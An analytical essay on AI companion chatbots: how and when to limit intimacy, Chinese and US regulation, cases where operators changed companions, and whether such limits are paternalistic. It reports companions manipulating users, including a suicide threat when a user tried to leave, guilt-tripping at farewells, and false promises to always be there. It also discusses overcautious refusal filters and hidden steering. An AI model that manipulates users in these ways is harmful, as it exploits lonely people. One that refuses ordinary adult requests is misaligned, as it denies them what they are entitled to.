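The most common failure is probably repetition. A question about the cousin is kind the first time, but by the tenth it is something Maya has to answer before she can talk about anything else. She might leave, or she might learn to say that she saw her cousin last week even if she didn't, and then the companion loses the little it knew about her life. Automatic warnings are often wrong, so many of the people it keeps asking will have been fine all along. A sensible default is to raise the subject once, follow up if Maya took up the idea, and then wait until she mentions it or something important changes.

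Advice to reconnect can be dangerous when the relationship was harmful. Maya may have stopped going to the dinners because her cousin humiliated her or kept borrowing money, so the companion should find out why the contact ended before it suggests resuming it. If she says that her cousin threatened her, the companion should help her think of somebody safer or a specialist service instead of offering to draft a friendly message. There seems to be no research on how often chatbots send people back to harmful relationships.

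The companion can also talk a user out of a good relationship after hearing one side of an argument. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that a single conversation with a flattering AI did not make people blame the other person more than a neutral AI did. This is mildly reassuring, but the experiment did not test the effect of complaining to an AI every night for six months.

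Some users have nobody to contact. One user quoted in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* described their social life as "basically nonexistent" after a relationship ended. Telling someone in that position to talk to a friend mainly reminds them of what they lack. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) finds that people often turned to companions because social anxiety, isolation or the lack of an accepting community made human connection feel out of reach. It recommends designing the companion as a temporary bridge to human relationships.

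The first person a companion helps a user connect with doesn't have to be a friend. In the trial that UBC describes, the students who became less lonely had been texting a fellow student chosen at random. A companion could help a user find an online group for people with the same illness, or practise what to say at a first meeting. Some people can't do even this, perhaps because they are too ill or because it isn't safe for them to be open about who they are. A companion that keeps presenting itself as a step towards human contact would be pointing them towards something they can't reach. Even if human ties deserve priority in general, these users are better served by a companion that is good company and stays alert for changes in their circumstances.

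## Limiting intimacy, from the start or later

A companion can be good company without telling the user that it loves them. How much limiting intimacy hurts the user depends on what the companion withholds and when it starts. A user who learns in the first week that a companion won't play a girlfriend can accept that or try another app, but one who has spent two years of evenings with it in that role may feel that they have lost a partner.

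### What a companion or its operator can limit

| Target | How the limit works | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Claims of feeling | The developer trains the model not to say that it loves, misses or needs the user | Hearing affection returned |
| Romantic roleplay | The model declines the scene, or the operator blocks it for some users, such as minors | A kind of fiction that many people enjoy harmlessly |
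| Unprompted messages | The operator turns off messages that the companion sends first | A sense that someone is thinking of them |
| Memory | The service stores less, deletes it sooner or lets the user choose what to keep | Not having to explain everything again |
| Session length | The service shows a reminder or ends the session after a set time | Company on a long night |
| Pace of disclosure | The companion lets the user raise intimate subjects and keeps its own early remarks less personal | The excitement of a quick connection |

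A limit on a companion's claims of feeling has to cover more than its chat replies. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* mentions a service called Nika AI, whose companions write a journal entry describing their feelings about a conversation once it passes 50 exchanges. A companion that never says "I love you" in a reply could still write it in the journal. The limit also has to be based on meaning, because a filter on the word "love" would block "I'd love to hear how the interview went."

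Turning off unprompted messages is probably the limit that takes the least away from the user. Maya can still open the app whenever she likes, but it won't message her while she is at work. If she wants a good-morning message, she can ask for one.

Memory is harder to limit well, because a companion that forgets can't notice that Maya has stopped mentioning her cousin. Limiting memory selectively might work better than shortening it. The companion could remember the cousin's name and the weekly dinners without opening Tuesday's chat with what Maya confessed on Monday. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* recommends giving users control over what a companion remembers. This is good for privacy but won't do much to slow attachment, since the most attached users will presumably keep everything.

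A time limit can be a reminder or a hard stop. A reminder is easy to ignore, and a hard stop may cut someone off just as they start to talk about what is bothering them. Either can miss heavy use if it counts only continuous time. Someone who chats for 20 minutes ten times a day spends over three hours on the app without having a long session.

The case for slowing disclosure comes from social penetration theory, which Hwang and colleagues apply to chatbots. The theory holds that people grow closer by telling each other personal things, and tell each other more as they grow closer. A companion controls only what it says and asks. It can't stop a user from describing their worst breakup on the first night, and it shouldn't try. But it can listen without inventing a heartbreak of its own or pressing for more.

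### The case for early limits

A limit that users know about from the start doesn't take away anything they already had, and it lets them decide whether they want a companion on those terms before they have a history with it. Such a limit also keeps the companion from making promises that its operator may not be able to keep. No company can guarantee that a character will still exist in five years, so it is risky to let a companion say "I'll always be here."

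Users may also lose less from early limits than it seems. In the steering-vector trial, warmer models left people more attached after a month without measurably improving their emotional health. But there is little evidence that slowing down would prevent attachment. A slow start may only postpone it, since people in Hwang and colleagues' study began to see a plain chatbot more like their own companions by the third weekly chat. Nobody seems to have tested a companion that limits intimacy for the first few weeks and then compared its users with others a year later.

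How much warmth a companion loses depends on how broad the limit is. A developer that trained out every sign of affection could remove most of the relief from loneliness that De Freitas and colleagues found with a caring chatbot. But a companion can make someone feel heard without declaring its love. It can decline to be Maya's boyfriend and still remember her difficult colleague, laugh at her joke about him and ask what happened next.

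Users also have to know about the limit. A paragraph in the terms of service isn't enough, because few people read it. If Maya asks in the second week whether the companion loves her, it could say, "I like talking with you, but I'm an AI and I won't tell you I'm in love. I'm happy to hear about your day, every day if you want." She may be disappointed, but she would have lost more if she had found out after two years.

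### China's rules on emotional dependence

China has gone furthest in writing such limits into law. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued Interim Measures on 10 April 2026, which took effect on 15 July. The law firm City-Yuwa translated all 32 articles into Japanese in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The measures apply to services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication and offer the public continuing emotional interaction. They don't cover customer service, work assistants or study tools unless these involve such interaction.

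The central prohibition is in Article 8. In City-Yuwa's translation, a provider must not cater to users excessively, induce emotional dependence or addiction, and so damage their real relationships. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), on a Chinese government website, lists the same elements in English with an "or" between them. On that reading, inducing dependence would be an offence even if the user still saw friends every weekend. Both versions target the provider's conduct, so a user who becomes attached without encouragement doesn't obviously put the provider in breach.

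Under Article 10, providers also may not make replacing social interaction or inducing dependence a goal of the service. They must be able to warn users about over-reliance and guide them on emotional boundaries. Under Article 18, a provider that notices signs of excessive dependence must remind the user, with a pop-up or something equally visible, that an AI generated the content. It must also prompt users to watch their time after every two hours of continuous use.

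The pop-up about AI would tell Maya nothing she doesn't already know.

The strictest limits protect children. Article 14 bars providers from offering minors virtual relatives or partners, and requires a parent's consent before a child under 14 uses any other service of this kind. For adults, the Measures prohibit pornographic content but not virtual partners. Article 6 encourages providers to expand companionship for older people.

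The largest companies nevertheless removed far more than the text requires. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, China's two biggest consumer AI apps, shut down the characters their users had built, as Tencent's Yuanbao had already done. All three companies kept their general assistants. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* points to the vague phrase "sustained emotional interaction", which leaves providers to judge what counts.

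Regulators can order a provider to stop offering the service, so a company with hundreds of millions of users may have thought it safer to delete one feature. The fines are too small to explain such caution. The maximum is 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health has been harmed.

### What American states restrict

American states have been much more reluctant to regulate closeness between adults and chatbots. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you*, count 11 states that had passed chatbot laws by June 2026. These laws set a short list of duties toward all users, typically to tell them that they are talking to an AI and to handle expressions of self-harm, and a longer list to protect minors.

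The restrictions on intimacy in Washington's and Oregon's chatbot laws protect minors. Washington's *ESHB 2225* requires operators to take reasonable measures against manipulative techniques that draw a minor into an emotional relationship with a chatbot or prolong one. IAPP's *A view from DC* quotes examples including imitating a romantic partnership and asking for purchases to keep the relationship going. Oregon's law requires operators to prevent chatbots from simulating romantic interest or emotional dependence with underage users, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*. It also applies more broadly than Washington's, because it covers users whom an operator has reason to believe are minors, while Washington's protections for minors depend on what the operator knows (Morgan Lewis, *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions*, 2026).

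*Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) describes the Oregon and Washington laws, which take effect in January 2027, as a next generation that extends regulation to design and engagement. But none of the 11 state laws appears to restrict romance or emotional closeness with adults, and Just Security finds no American statute that resembles China's general rule against inducing dependence.

Seven of the 11 states listed in MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* require that adults be reminded every three hours that they are talking to an AI. The other four require such reminders only for minors. Maya stops after about two hours, so she would probably never see an American reminder and might narrowly miss the Chinese one.

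### Whether restriction leaves lonely people worse off

When the Chinese services closed, some users objected that officials had overlooked people with nobody else to talk to. Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer quoted in ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026), had moved to Chengdu for her first job without knowing anyone her own age there. She said she needed somebody experienced who could tolerate her, and AI met that need. She wasn't especially attached to it herself, but she said not everyone has enough support in real life.

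This loss differs from the grief of people who already had a companion. A newcomer to a city who never finds one won't mourn it or complain to a ministry, so the loss is easy to overlook. It is also hard to measure. Someone like Song may have lost a useful stopgap or gained a reason to join something, depending on what else was available.

Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) describes a case that supports both sides. A woman surnamed Chen built a Doubao character from her ex-boyfriend's background, personality and recorded voice, and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. Talking to the character let her say things she had kept to herself, but it also made her cling to the past, and she began to value the character above her memories of the man. An early limit might have spared her much of this. But she remained attached after the feature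 was shut down. She tried to move the character to another app, then paid to have a new one made elsewhere, and said she would gladly pay Doubao to bring the feature back.

Reporters look for people who are upset, so these accounts can't show how most users reacted. Just Security notes that some parents were relieved. It also notes that smaller apps kept running after the big ones closed their characters, so the most determined users may have moved to services that regulators watch less closely.

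A narrow limit avoids much of this problem. Song needed patience and experience from her chatbot, which could still have offered both under a rule against jealousy, invented suffering and declarations of love. Removing the characters altogether ended the companionship as well as the romance.

### What happened when companies changed existing companions

Replika's removal of erotic roleplay in February 2023 is the best-known case of a limit imposed late. Days earlier, Italy's data protection authority had ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of risks to children. Companions that users had treated as partners for months now deflected their advances. Moderators of the app's Reddit forum posted links to suicide-prevention resources. In March, the company restored the feature for users who had joined before February.

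In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), De Freitas and colleagues studied how users reacted when the app removed sexual content. Many felt that their companion had become somebody else. The more they felt this, the more they mourned the old companion and the less they valued the new one. Experiments had similar results. The loss of sexual content may therefore have mattered less than the loss of a familiar personality, which suggests that a company could impose the same limit with less harm if the companion otherwise stayed recognisable.

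OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o shows that a company can reduce closeness without meaning to. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older model from ChatGPT without advance warning. Many users found the new model colder, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. ChatGPT has so many users that even this small share was a lot of people, probably including many of the most attached.

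Lai (2026), in *"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"*, analysed 1,482 social media posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. Some people had built their work around the model, and others had come to see it as a companion. Being denied a choice helped turn private complaints into a collective protest about users' rights. Posts from a campaign can't show how the average user felt, but these suggest that people resented both the change and how OpenAI made it.

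Chinese users raised the same complaint. A 24-year-old postgraduate surnamed Li told Sixth Tone that she could understand the business and regulatory reasons, but that shutting down so bluntly disregarded what users had invested. She had been talking to her character for more than five hours a day.

### A companion that turned impersonal overnight

*SODP Learning Collaborative on Patient AI Use*, a teaching case for clinicians from the medical journal publisher JMIR, follows Sofia, a 37-year-old freelance copy-editor with social anxiety, through a change of this kind from beginning to end. JMIR doesn't state whether she is a real patient, a composite or an invention, so the case can illustrate how such a loss might unfold, but it is not evidence that this one happened or of how often such losses occur.

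Sofia starts using a general-purpose chatbot for style questions and names it Stevie. In the fifth week, Stevie says their talks feel "a bit like dating, in the best way", which delights her. They start writing fantasy stories together, with themselves as characters, for one to three hours at a time. Her mood improves and she works more. She also stops calling her older sister, whom she used to consult every day for reassurance, and takes this as a sign that she is doing better. In the fifth month, an update makes the chatbot formal and apparently wipes its memory. Within three weeks she meets the criteria for a depressive episode, and she spends hours a day trying to rebuild Stevie on two other platforms.

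The chat excerpts in JMIR's *Supplementary Material · Case #3* show why the new replies hurt. When Sofia begs the chatbot to remember her, it answers that it is a language model and cannot form relationships. It apologises for "any confusion" and suggests a friend, a family member or a mental health professional. Each statement is defensible alone, but the chatbot treats their history as a misunderstanding, even though she can scroll up and read it, and never tells her what happened.

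A better reply would have been just as honest: "The company updated this system, and I can't see our earlier conversations. You did nothing to cause that. I can't be your girlfriend, but you can tell me about the archipelago, and I'd like to hear how you're doing." The archipelago is the setting of their stories, so this reply would have let her keep the one part of the relationship that was also her own creative work.

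Much of the harm in this story goes back to the fifth week, when Stevie brought up dating. Stevie later promised Sofia that it wasn't going anywhere and was interested in nobody's evenings but hers. Sofia would have lost very little from a limit on unprompted romance in the fifth week, because she had come for help with copy-editing and maps. Clinicians who discuss the case have to decide whether she was getting better in those months or was getting the same reassurance from a source that never tired of giving it, and the story is consistent with both readings.

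### How to reduce closeness with less harm

Suppose Maya's AI companion has been telling her for months that it loves her, and the operator decides that its companions will no longer say this to users. The operator can't avoid disappointing her, but it has a good deal of control over how it makes the change.

Limiting intimacy later should begin with notice. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Doubao announced on 3 July that its characters would go offline on 15 July. It gives 10 July as Qwen's closing date, which would have left users even less time, but Sixth Tone gives 15 July. Article 20 of the Chinese Measures requires advance notice when a service ends but sets no minimum period. No study has established how long is enough. A month or more seems reasonable for a relationship that took a year to form, since people need time to save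 what they want and to tell someone about it. Some changes can't wait. If a companion has been encouraging self-harm or sexual roleplay with a child, for example, the operator should stop that behaviour at once and take more care over everything else.

The operator should explain the change truthfully and say who made the decision. Doubao described its shutdown as an adjustment to product functions, although Chinese state media tied it to the new rules. Users who don't get a convincing reason will come up with their own. Song, for example, repeated a common suspicion that the government wanted women to give up virtual boyfriends and have more children. Maya's operator could write, "From 1 March, companions will stop saying they are in love with users. We think this led some people to rely on their companions in ways that hurt them. You did nothing wrong, and your companion will keep its name,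 its memory and its sense of humour."

The operator then has to keep that last promise. The Replika study suggests that people grieve most when the companion seems to have become somebody else. If Maya's companion teased her in February, it should still tease her in March. When she says "I love you", it might answer, "I know these talks matter to you, and I'm glad you're here," rather than recite a policy.

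A gradual change may be easier to bear than a sudden one. The companion could first stop initiating romantic exchanges, then respond more lightly when the user starts them, and after a few weeks decline them. Nobody seems to have tested this, and it could go badly. To Maya, a companion that cools a little every week looks like a partner who is losing interest, and she might try harder to win it back. So the operator should tell her the schedule in advance. If she would rather not wait, she should be able to switch to the final version on the first day.

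She should also be able to take her history with her. Article 16 of the Measures gives users the right to copy and delete their chat records, and Doubao left its data available for three months after the shutdown. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* cites research that treats the end of such a relationship as something to plan for, with notice, help with the transition and a history that users can move elsewhere. It also cites work on how people may struggle to remove sensitive things they disclosed. Maya, for example, may want to keep the stories but erase what she said about her cousin.

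Exported records don't recreate a companion, however. Doubao's users could move their characters to a sister app called Maoxiang, but Chen found that hers was never the same, and Sofia's notes didn't restore Stevie. If an operator advertises a transfer as a continuation, users may spend hours trying in vain to fix the new character and go through a second loss. It would be more honest to offer the records as a keepsake and say that a character built from them elsewhere will probably behave differently.

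Some people will want to say goodbye. Li Linlin, who had exchanged about 700,000 words with her companion over two years, told the Associated Press that she never got to. Chen Yu, a doctoral student at Fudan University who studies AI companionship, wants platforms to give users ways to mourn, save memories and move characters. She thinks people can recover only once others acknowledge their distress. That may be too strong, but telling people their companion was only software is unlikely to help, since *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* found that knowing this did not prevent grief.

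Finally, the operator should offer help beyond the app. A link to a crisis line is necessary but won't do much for someone who is miserable but not in crisis. A staffed support address would help, and so might a forum where people don't have to explain why they are upset. The companion can also help, because Maya has mentioned people in her life to it. In the last week before the change, it could ask whether there is anyone she'd like to tell.

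An operator could spare existing users the loss of a partner by applying a new limit only to new users, as Replika in effect did when it restored roleplay for existing ones. But if the operator believes the old behaviour was harming people, this keeps it in place for the users who have been most exposed to it. A reasonable compromise is to let existing users keep harmless fictions, such as a pet name or a shared story, but to stop the companion from acting jealous or pleading for attention with any user.

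### Letting the user leave

Users also end these relationships themselves, and many companions make it hard. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* describes a companion that threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. The paper calls such designs "relationship-based deceptive patterns" because they benefit the product by exploiting people's habit of looking after a relationship.

Pressuring users to stay when they say goodbye increases engagement, the measure that companies watch. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps. In more than a third of them, the companion pressured the user to stay, for example by using guilt, hinting that it had something more to share, or ignoring the goodbye. In experiments, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed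 out of curiosity and anger, and they did not enjoy the conversation more.

Unlike most limits, a limit on replies that make users feel guilty for leaving takes away almost nothing they want. Article 19 of the Chinese Measures requires providers to stop promptly when a user of any age asks to leave, and forbids them to get in the way by continuing the conversation. Oregon bars chatbots from simulating emotional distress when a user wants to end a conversation, but only if the user is a minor. There is precedent for protecting adults too. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* points to a permanent order from the US Federal Trade Commission that restricts deceptive advertising by the dating company Match Group and requires it to make cancellation simpler.

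If Maya says she is deleting the app, her companion could reply, "Thanks for telling me. You can download our chats first if you'd like, or delete them. I hope the new city gets easier." It shouldn't ask her to reconsider, and the operator shouldn't email her a week later in the companion's voice saying it misses her. Most of the people in Chen and Hiniker's interviews who broke up with their companions came back, and Maya may well do the same. If she does, the companion should greet her without reproach and ask how she has been, rather than assume she wants the old routine again.

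## The objection that such guidance is paternalistic

When Maya deletes the app, her companion treats the decision as hers and lets her go. Critics ask why a developer shouldn't treat her nightly talks the same way. In *The Same Weights*, cindieknzz makes this complaint as a user. She lives with chronic illness and had spent months building a companion on top of Claude, with its own memory and history. One morning she opened the ordinary app on her phone, asked for him and got a polite refusal. She suspects that a separate filter for emotional over-reliance had stepped in, though she can't see inside the service to rule out a change in the model's training. She accepts that a companion can take over a person's life, but she objects to what she calls "automated paternalism with a warm voice", in which a system decides, for an adult it has never met, which relationships are good for her.

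### What counts as paternalism

*Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines an act or omission as paternalistic if it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and solely for their own good. Clear cases of interference include force, lying and withholding information that the person has a right to. Dworkin is less sure about a father who distrusts one child's financial sense and leaves that child's share to a sibling to manage. The child has no legal claim to the money, so it is unclear what the father has interfered with.

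A companion that won't say "I love you" is in much the same position as that father. Maya has no claim to those words, and she can look for them elsewhere. So if paternalism requires interference, the limiting stance isn't paternalistic, as long as the companion is open about it.

Other accounts of paternalism focus on the attitude behind the act. *Paternalism and our Rational Powers* (Cholbi, 2016) builds on two of them. Seana Shiffrin holds that paternalists put their own judgement in place of another person's on a matter that is that person's to decide. Jonathan Quong holds that they act on a negative judgement about someone's ability to reason, keep to a decision or manage their emotions. Neither account requires force, and Cholbi argues that an omission can be paternalistic too.

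A developer may have every right to decide what its product says and still act paternalistically in using that right. *On the Normative Connection between Paternalism and Rights* (Sheintul, 2022) discusses a similar case. Rob hides the keys to his own car so that his friend Fatima can't drive to a loud concert, because her doctors have warned that she may lose her hearing. The car is Rob's, but he has still taken over a decision that belongs to Fatima. Sheintul counts intimate relationships among the matters that adults are entitled to run for themselves.

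On these accounts, the reason for a refusal matters more than its wording. Maya's companion implies nothing about her judgement if it won't say it loves her because that would be untrue, but the same refusal is paternalistic if the developer thinks that people like her can't hear such words without harming themselves. Fox (2019) doubts that paternalism is especially insulting and sees only an acute lack of respect for the person's agency. That description may suit companions better, since a developer who writes one rule for millions of users has formed no opinion of Maya but can still fail to respect her by ignoring what she says.

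The serving stance can also be paternalistic. A companion that tells Maya there is nowhere it would rather be, purely to cheer her up, is acting like a doctor who falsely assures a patient that his illness isn't fatal. A companion that is about to lose its memory in an update, and keeps quiet to avoid spoiling her evening, is also withholding information for her own good.

### Refusing, suggesting and steering

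The method matters at least as much as the stance:

| Method | Example | If paternalism requires interference | If a low view of her judgement is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | "I won't say I'm in love with you" | Not paternalistic | Paternalistic if doubt about her judgement is the reason |
| Open suggestion | "Do you miss the dinners?" | Not paternalistic | Usually not, because she can weigh it and say no |
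| Hidden steering | Replies grow duller after the first hour, and nobody tells her | Probably paternalistic, since it bypasses her choice | Paternalistic |

Giving someone reasons is usually not paternalistic, because it invites them to use their own judgement. But Cholbi, citing George Tsai, notes that reasons can become pressure if there are too many of them or they come at the wrong time or in the wrong tone. If Maya is crying at one in the morning and the companion gives her five arguments for ringing her cousin, she has little chance to think about any of them.

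Repeating a suggestion can also make it paternalistic. Sheintul compares two birthday presents. Amy gives her colleague Sam a book because he has told her that he likes reading, and nobody would object. But if Sam has said that he dislikes reading and doesn't want a book, and Amy gives him one anyway because she thinks he is missing out, she has taken over a decision that was his. The companion's first question about the dinners is like the welcome book, but asking again after Maya has told it to stop is like giving the unwelcome one.

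Some users give even an open suggestion great weight. Sharma and colleagues found clusters of conversations in which people asked Claude questions such as "am I selfish" or "do I owe her", accepted the answer without weighing it, and made major decisions about confronting relatives or cutting off contact. Such a user would take "You should call your cousin" almost as an order. A question leaves more of the thinking to the user.

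Hidden steering is harder to defend, and users can rarely tell when it is happening. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) warns that chatbots may influence people's beliefs under the guise of neutrality, safety or helpfulness, and that companies rarely disclose this. Dworkin distinguishes several degrees of openness. The message and purpose of a health warning on a cigarette packet are both obvious. Students in a cafeteria can see that the fruit is at eye level, but they may not know that someone put it there to make them eat more of it. Similarly, Maya might notice that her companion's replies get shorter late at night without realising that this is deliberate.

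The companion could tell her, "I keep my replies short after midnight so that it's easier to stop. You can turn that off." The measure could still work if she knows about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites research on end-of-life care by Lowenstein and colleagues (2014), in which a default choice had just as much effect when people knew that someone had picked it for its effectiveness. Late-night chats are a very different setting, but the result weakens the case for keeping a helpful influence secret.

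Some hidden influences are worse than others. Cholbi distinguishes three abilities that a paternalist can interfere with: seeing an option as worth considering, choosing between options, and carrying out a choice. He imagines a recovered alcoholic who deceives her adult child to keep him from drinking. Keeping him ignorant of alcohol would be the most serious interference, and exaggerating its dangers would be less serious. Hiding a heavy-drinking friend's invitation after he has decided not to drink would be the least serious.

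A companion could interfere with Maya in all three ways. It could steer every conversation so that spending evenings alone with it never came up as a reasonable way to live. It could exaggerate what loneliness does to people's health. Or, if she had said she wanted to be asleep by 11:00, it could fake a technical fault at 10:55. All three are deceptive, but the last serves her own goal. Cholbi argues that a paternalist who could interfere in any of these ways should choose the least intrusive one. So a companion that intervenes should start with what Maya has already said she wants, and it can help her with that openly.

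### Whether adults may simply choose

Dworkin's essay *Paternalism* starts from John Stuart Mill's principle that nobody may tell an adult not to do as he chooses with his own life for his own benefit. Mill thought that anyone who wants to interfere with a competent adult has to justify it, whereas with a child, anyone who objects to interference has to make the case. Maya is 34 and is doing nothing to her cousin that a busy job wouldn't also do, so the developer has to justify interfering.

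The most common reply is soft paternalism, the view that others may intervene only where a choice may be uninformed, impaired or not truly the person's own. Hard paternalism allows intervention even where the choice is informed, competent and voluntary. Joel Feinberg developed the soft view in the most detail. In *Mill versus Paternalism*, Arneson (1980) summarises it as allowing the state to stop people from harming themselves only when their conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or when a brief intervention is needed to find out whether it is.

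Grill's *Normative and non-normative concepts* lists Feinberg's tests of whether a choice is voluntary enough. The person must be basically competent, well informed, and not manipulated or coerced. Her choice must also be free of distorting circumstances such as fatigue, agitation, passion, pain, neurosis and time pressure.

These tests make sense only if the distorting circumstance explains the choice. If we applied them literally, Maya would fail most nights, because she is tired, has had a bad day and may be in love. So would many people who ring their partner at midnight, and a strict rule against choices made in passion would invalidate most decisions to marry. It is hard to attribute six months of Maya's evenings to fatigue when she was rested and cheerful on some of them.

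If Maya had tried to cut down and couldn't, or believed the companion suffered whenever she went out, that would be better evidence of impaired choice. Harvard Gazette's *Got emotional wellness app?* (2025) says attachment is not a problem in itself, but describes a "dysfunctional emotional dependence" in which people keep using an app even after its behaviour has harmed their mental health. This is a useful sign because it concerns what people do when an app harms them, not how fond of it they are.

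*The Code That Binds Us*, by Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, goes further, arguing that people who find it very hard or impossible to part with an AI assistant are less able to make free and informed decisions. That doesn't seem to follow if the difficulty of parting is the only evidence. A widower may be unable to imagine life without his dog and still judge soberly whether he can afford the vet. But the paper is mainly concerned with exploitation, such as using someone's feelings to get private data out of them, and it recommends that developers not design assistants to create emotional dependence. A developer can follow that advice without deciding that Maya can't judge for herself.

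Even good evidence of impairment justifies only a limited response. Under Feinberg's version of soft paternalism, others may give the person information and point out flaws in her reasoning, but must respect her choice if she then makes it voluntarily. That supports telling Maya that the companion isn't waiting for her, or asking about the dinners, but not a permanent ban on affection for every adult.

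Control also has drawbacks when the user is clearly impaired. *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (2026) looks at AI tools for people with cognitive impairments. One participant liked chatting with AI so much that a doctor recommended an interface that discouraged continuous use. The paper also found that caregiver-operated controls could leave users with less say over their own information.

### Ranking human ties above other goods

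A second complaint is that developers have no business telling people that a cousin is worth more than a chatbot. Here it helps to distinguish weak from strong paternalism. A weak paternalist interferes only when people choose a poor way of getting what they themselves want, while a strong paternalist will also overrule what they want. In Dworkin's example, someone who cares more about safety than convenience but doesn't bother with a seat belt is failing by her own standards, so a weak paternalist could intervene. Only a strong paternalist would impose a helmet on a motorcyclist who would rather feel the wind in her hair than be safer.

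If Maya wants friends in the new city but spends every free evening with her companion, a question about her cousin is about how to reach a goal she already has. If she has thought about it and prefers the companion, urging her to see her cousin challenges the goal itself and needs a much stronger justification. *Positive Alignment* (2026) raises the question of who has the standing to define a flourishing life, and lists individuals, communities, AI companies and democratic institutions as candidates. A company that profits from a particular definition is a poor choice to decide alone.

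Defenders of the encouraging stance can avoid much of this dispute by sticking to facts. A cousin can drive Maya to hospital or notice that she looks ill, and Maya's access to her cousin doesn't depend on a company keeping a service running. Maya can weigh these facts without agreeing that human ties matter more in themselves. The companion should be equally frank that a cousin can be unkind, and will usually be asleep if Maya needs to talk at two in the morning.

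OpenAI's rule against undermining a user's capacity or desire for human contact reflects both kinds of concern. Protecting the capacity keeps options open whatever the user values, since someone who can make friends can still decide not to. Protecting the desire comes closer to choosing the user's ends for them. People sometimes lose their taste for company after long reflection, and a few become hermits. The rule is easiest to defend if it only bars the companion from eroding the desire, for example by running down Maya's friends, and doesn't require it to revive a desire she has lost for reasons of her own.

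Manzini and colleagues take a similarly modest position. They set minimum requirements for any relationship with an assistant, and otherwise let people decide what kind of relationship they want, if any. They worry that an AI that always agrees will hinder people's personal growth, but they don't think everyone has to use an assistant for self-improvement.

### Acting on what little the model knows

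cindieknzz compares the filter that she thinks refused her to a bouncer who checks names against a list. It sees the words "I need you" and can't tell whether they come from someone who is falling apart or from someone who has finished everything the day required and has a migraine. Her own test is whether the relationship leaves a person more or less able to take part in their life. It is a good test, and no filter can apply it to a single phrase. She says that she passes it, which may well be true, but people aren't always reliable judges of this. The software developer who came to believe that her husband was writing the chatbot's messages had also felt better in the early months.

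A companion that doesn't know enough about a user's situation has reason to avoid any forceful response, including a reassuring one. If it doesn't know why the dinners stopped, it has no better grounds for telling Maya that her life is fine as it is than for telling her to ring her cousin.

Mill's best-known example suggests an alternative. A man is about to walk across a damaged bridge, and we can't warn him because he speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist would hold him back just long enough to find out whether he knows about the danger, and would let him cross if he does. Force is reasonable here only because we can't talk to him. Maya and her companion talk for two hours a night, so it can ask her whether she knows the risks of relying on it.

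Asking is also more respectful than silent monitoring. Cholbi quotes Ian Carter, who thinks that respect involves not looking past how people present themselves to grade their competence, at least while they are above a basic minimum. A companion that scored Maya's judgement every evening would fall short of this even if it never acted on the scores. cindieknzz wants a system that knows her better, so that a refusal can take account of her life. This is compatible with Carter's view because she built the memory herself and decided what to put in it.

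### Who bears the cost

A limit on every user's companion interferes with many people to protect a few. Most of those who lose something would have been fine without the limit. It would be false to tell them the limit is for their own good, because they are giving something up to protect strangers. People often accept such sacrifices, but whether this one is fair depends on how much these users lose and how badly off they already are.

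Isolated people can lose a lot when an AI companion limits their reliance on it. cindieknzz compares her companion to a mobility aid, whose value depends on whether it lets a person move, even if frequent use looks like dependence. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) describes users who took abrupt safety messages as outright rejection, and some who felt they had to "fight with AI to get empathy". It argues that ending a conversation this way can leave people in severe distress without support, and so may increase the danger the message was meant to reduce. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) says that people who meet overly restrictive replies tend to give up or find a way around them, but it also argues that a system that simply complies has abandoned its duty of care.

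Others think that companies are doing too little. TechRadar's *OpenAI's high-minded approach to AI-human relationships ignores reality* argues that ChatGPT should suggest a break to people who talk to it for hours a day as if it were their partner, and that any AI that takes part in romantic roleplay should remind users that it isn't alive. It responds to the view that people should be free to use AI however they like by comparing such safeguards to playground fences and roller coaster seat belts.

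The seat-belt comparison fits some limits better than others. It fits a rule against guilt-tripping people who say goodbye, which hardly changes the conversation. But a reminder halfway through a love scene interrupts what the user came for. Limits on affection itself therefore need evidence of a substantial benefit. So far there is little, since the steering-vector trial found no average harm to emotional health that a limit could prevent.

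### Concern for users or fear of lawsuits

Companies have their own reasons to keep users at an emotional distance. Browning (2026) reports that wrongful-death suits against companion companies are pending in several American states. Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment* describes a suit against OpenAI by the parents of a user named Raine, who took his own life. They allege that OpenAI made the chatbot emotionally responsive to maximise engagement, and that this design encouraged a dependence that ended in his death. The article also reports legal scholar Clare Huntington's argument that product liability law should take account of the continuing emotional relationship between a user and a companion. If courts accept this, an affectionate reply could be used as evidence against the company that made the model.

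A company that limits intimacy only to avoid being sued isn't being paternalistic in Dworkin's sense, since it isn't acting for Maya's good. The philosopher Daniel Groll, who devised the case of Rob's keys, similarly argues that if Rob had hidden them mainly to save petrol, he would not have infringed Fatima's right to look after her own good. But not being paternalistic doesn't make the company's conduct any better. Maya still loses the same words, and if the company tells her that it is protecting her well-being, it also misleads her.

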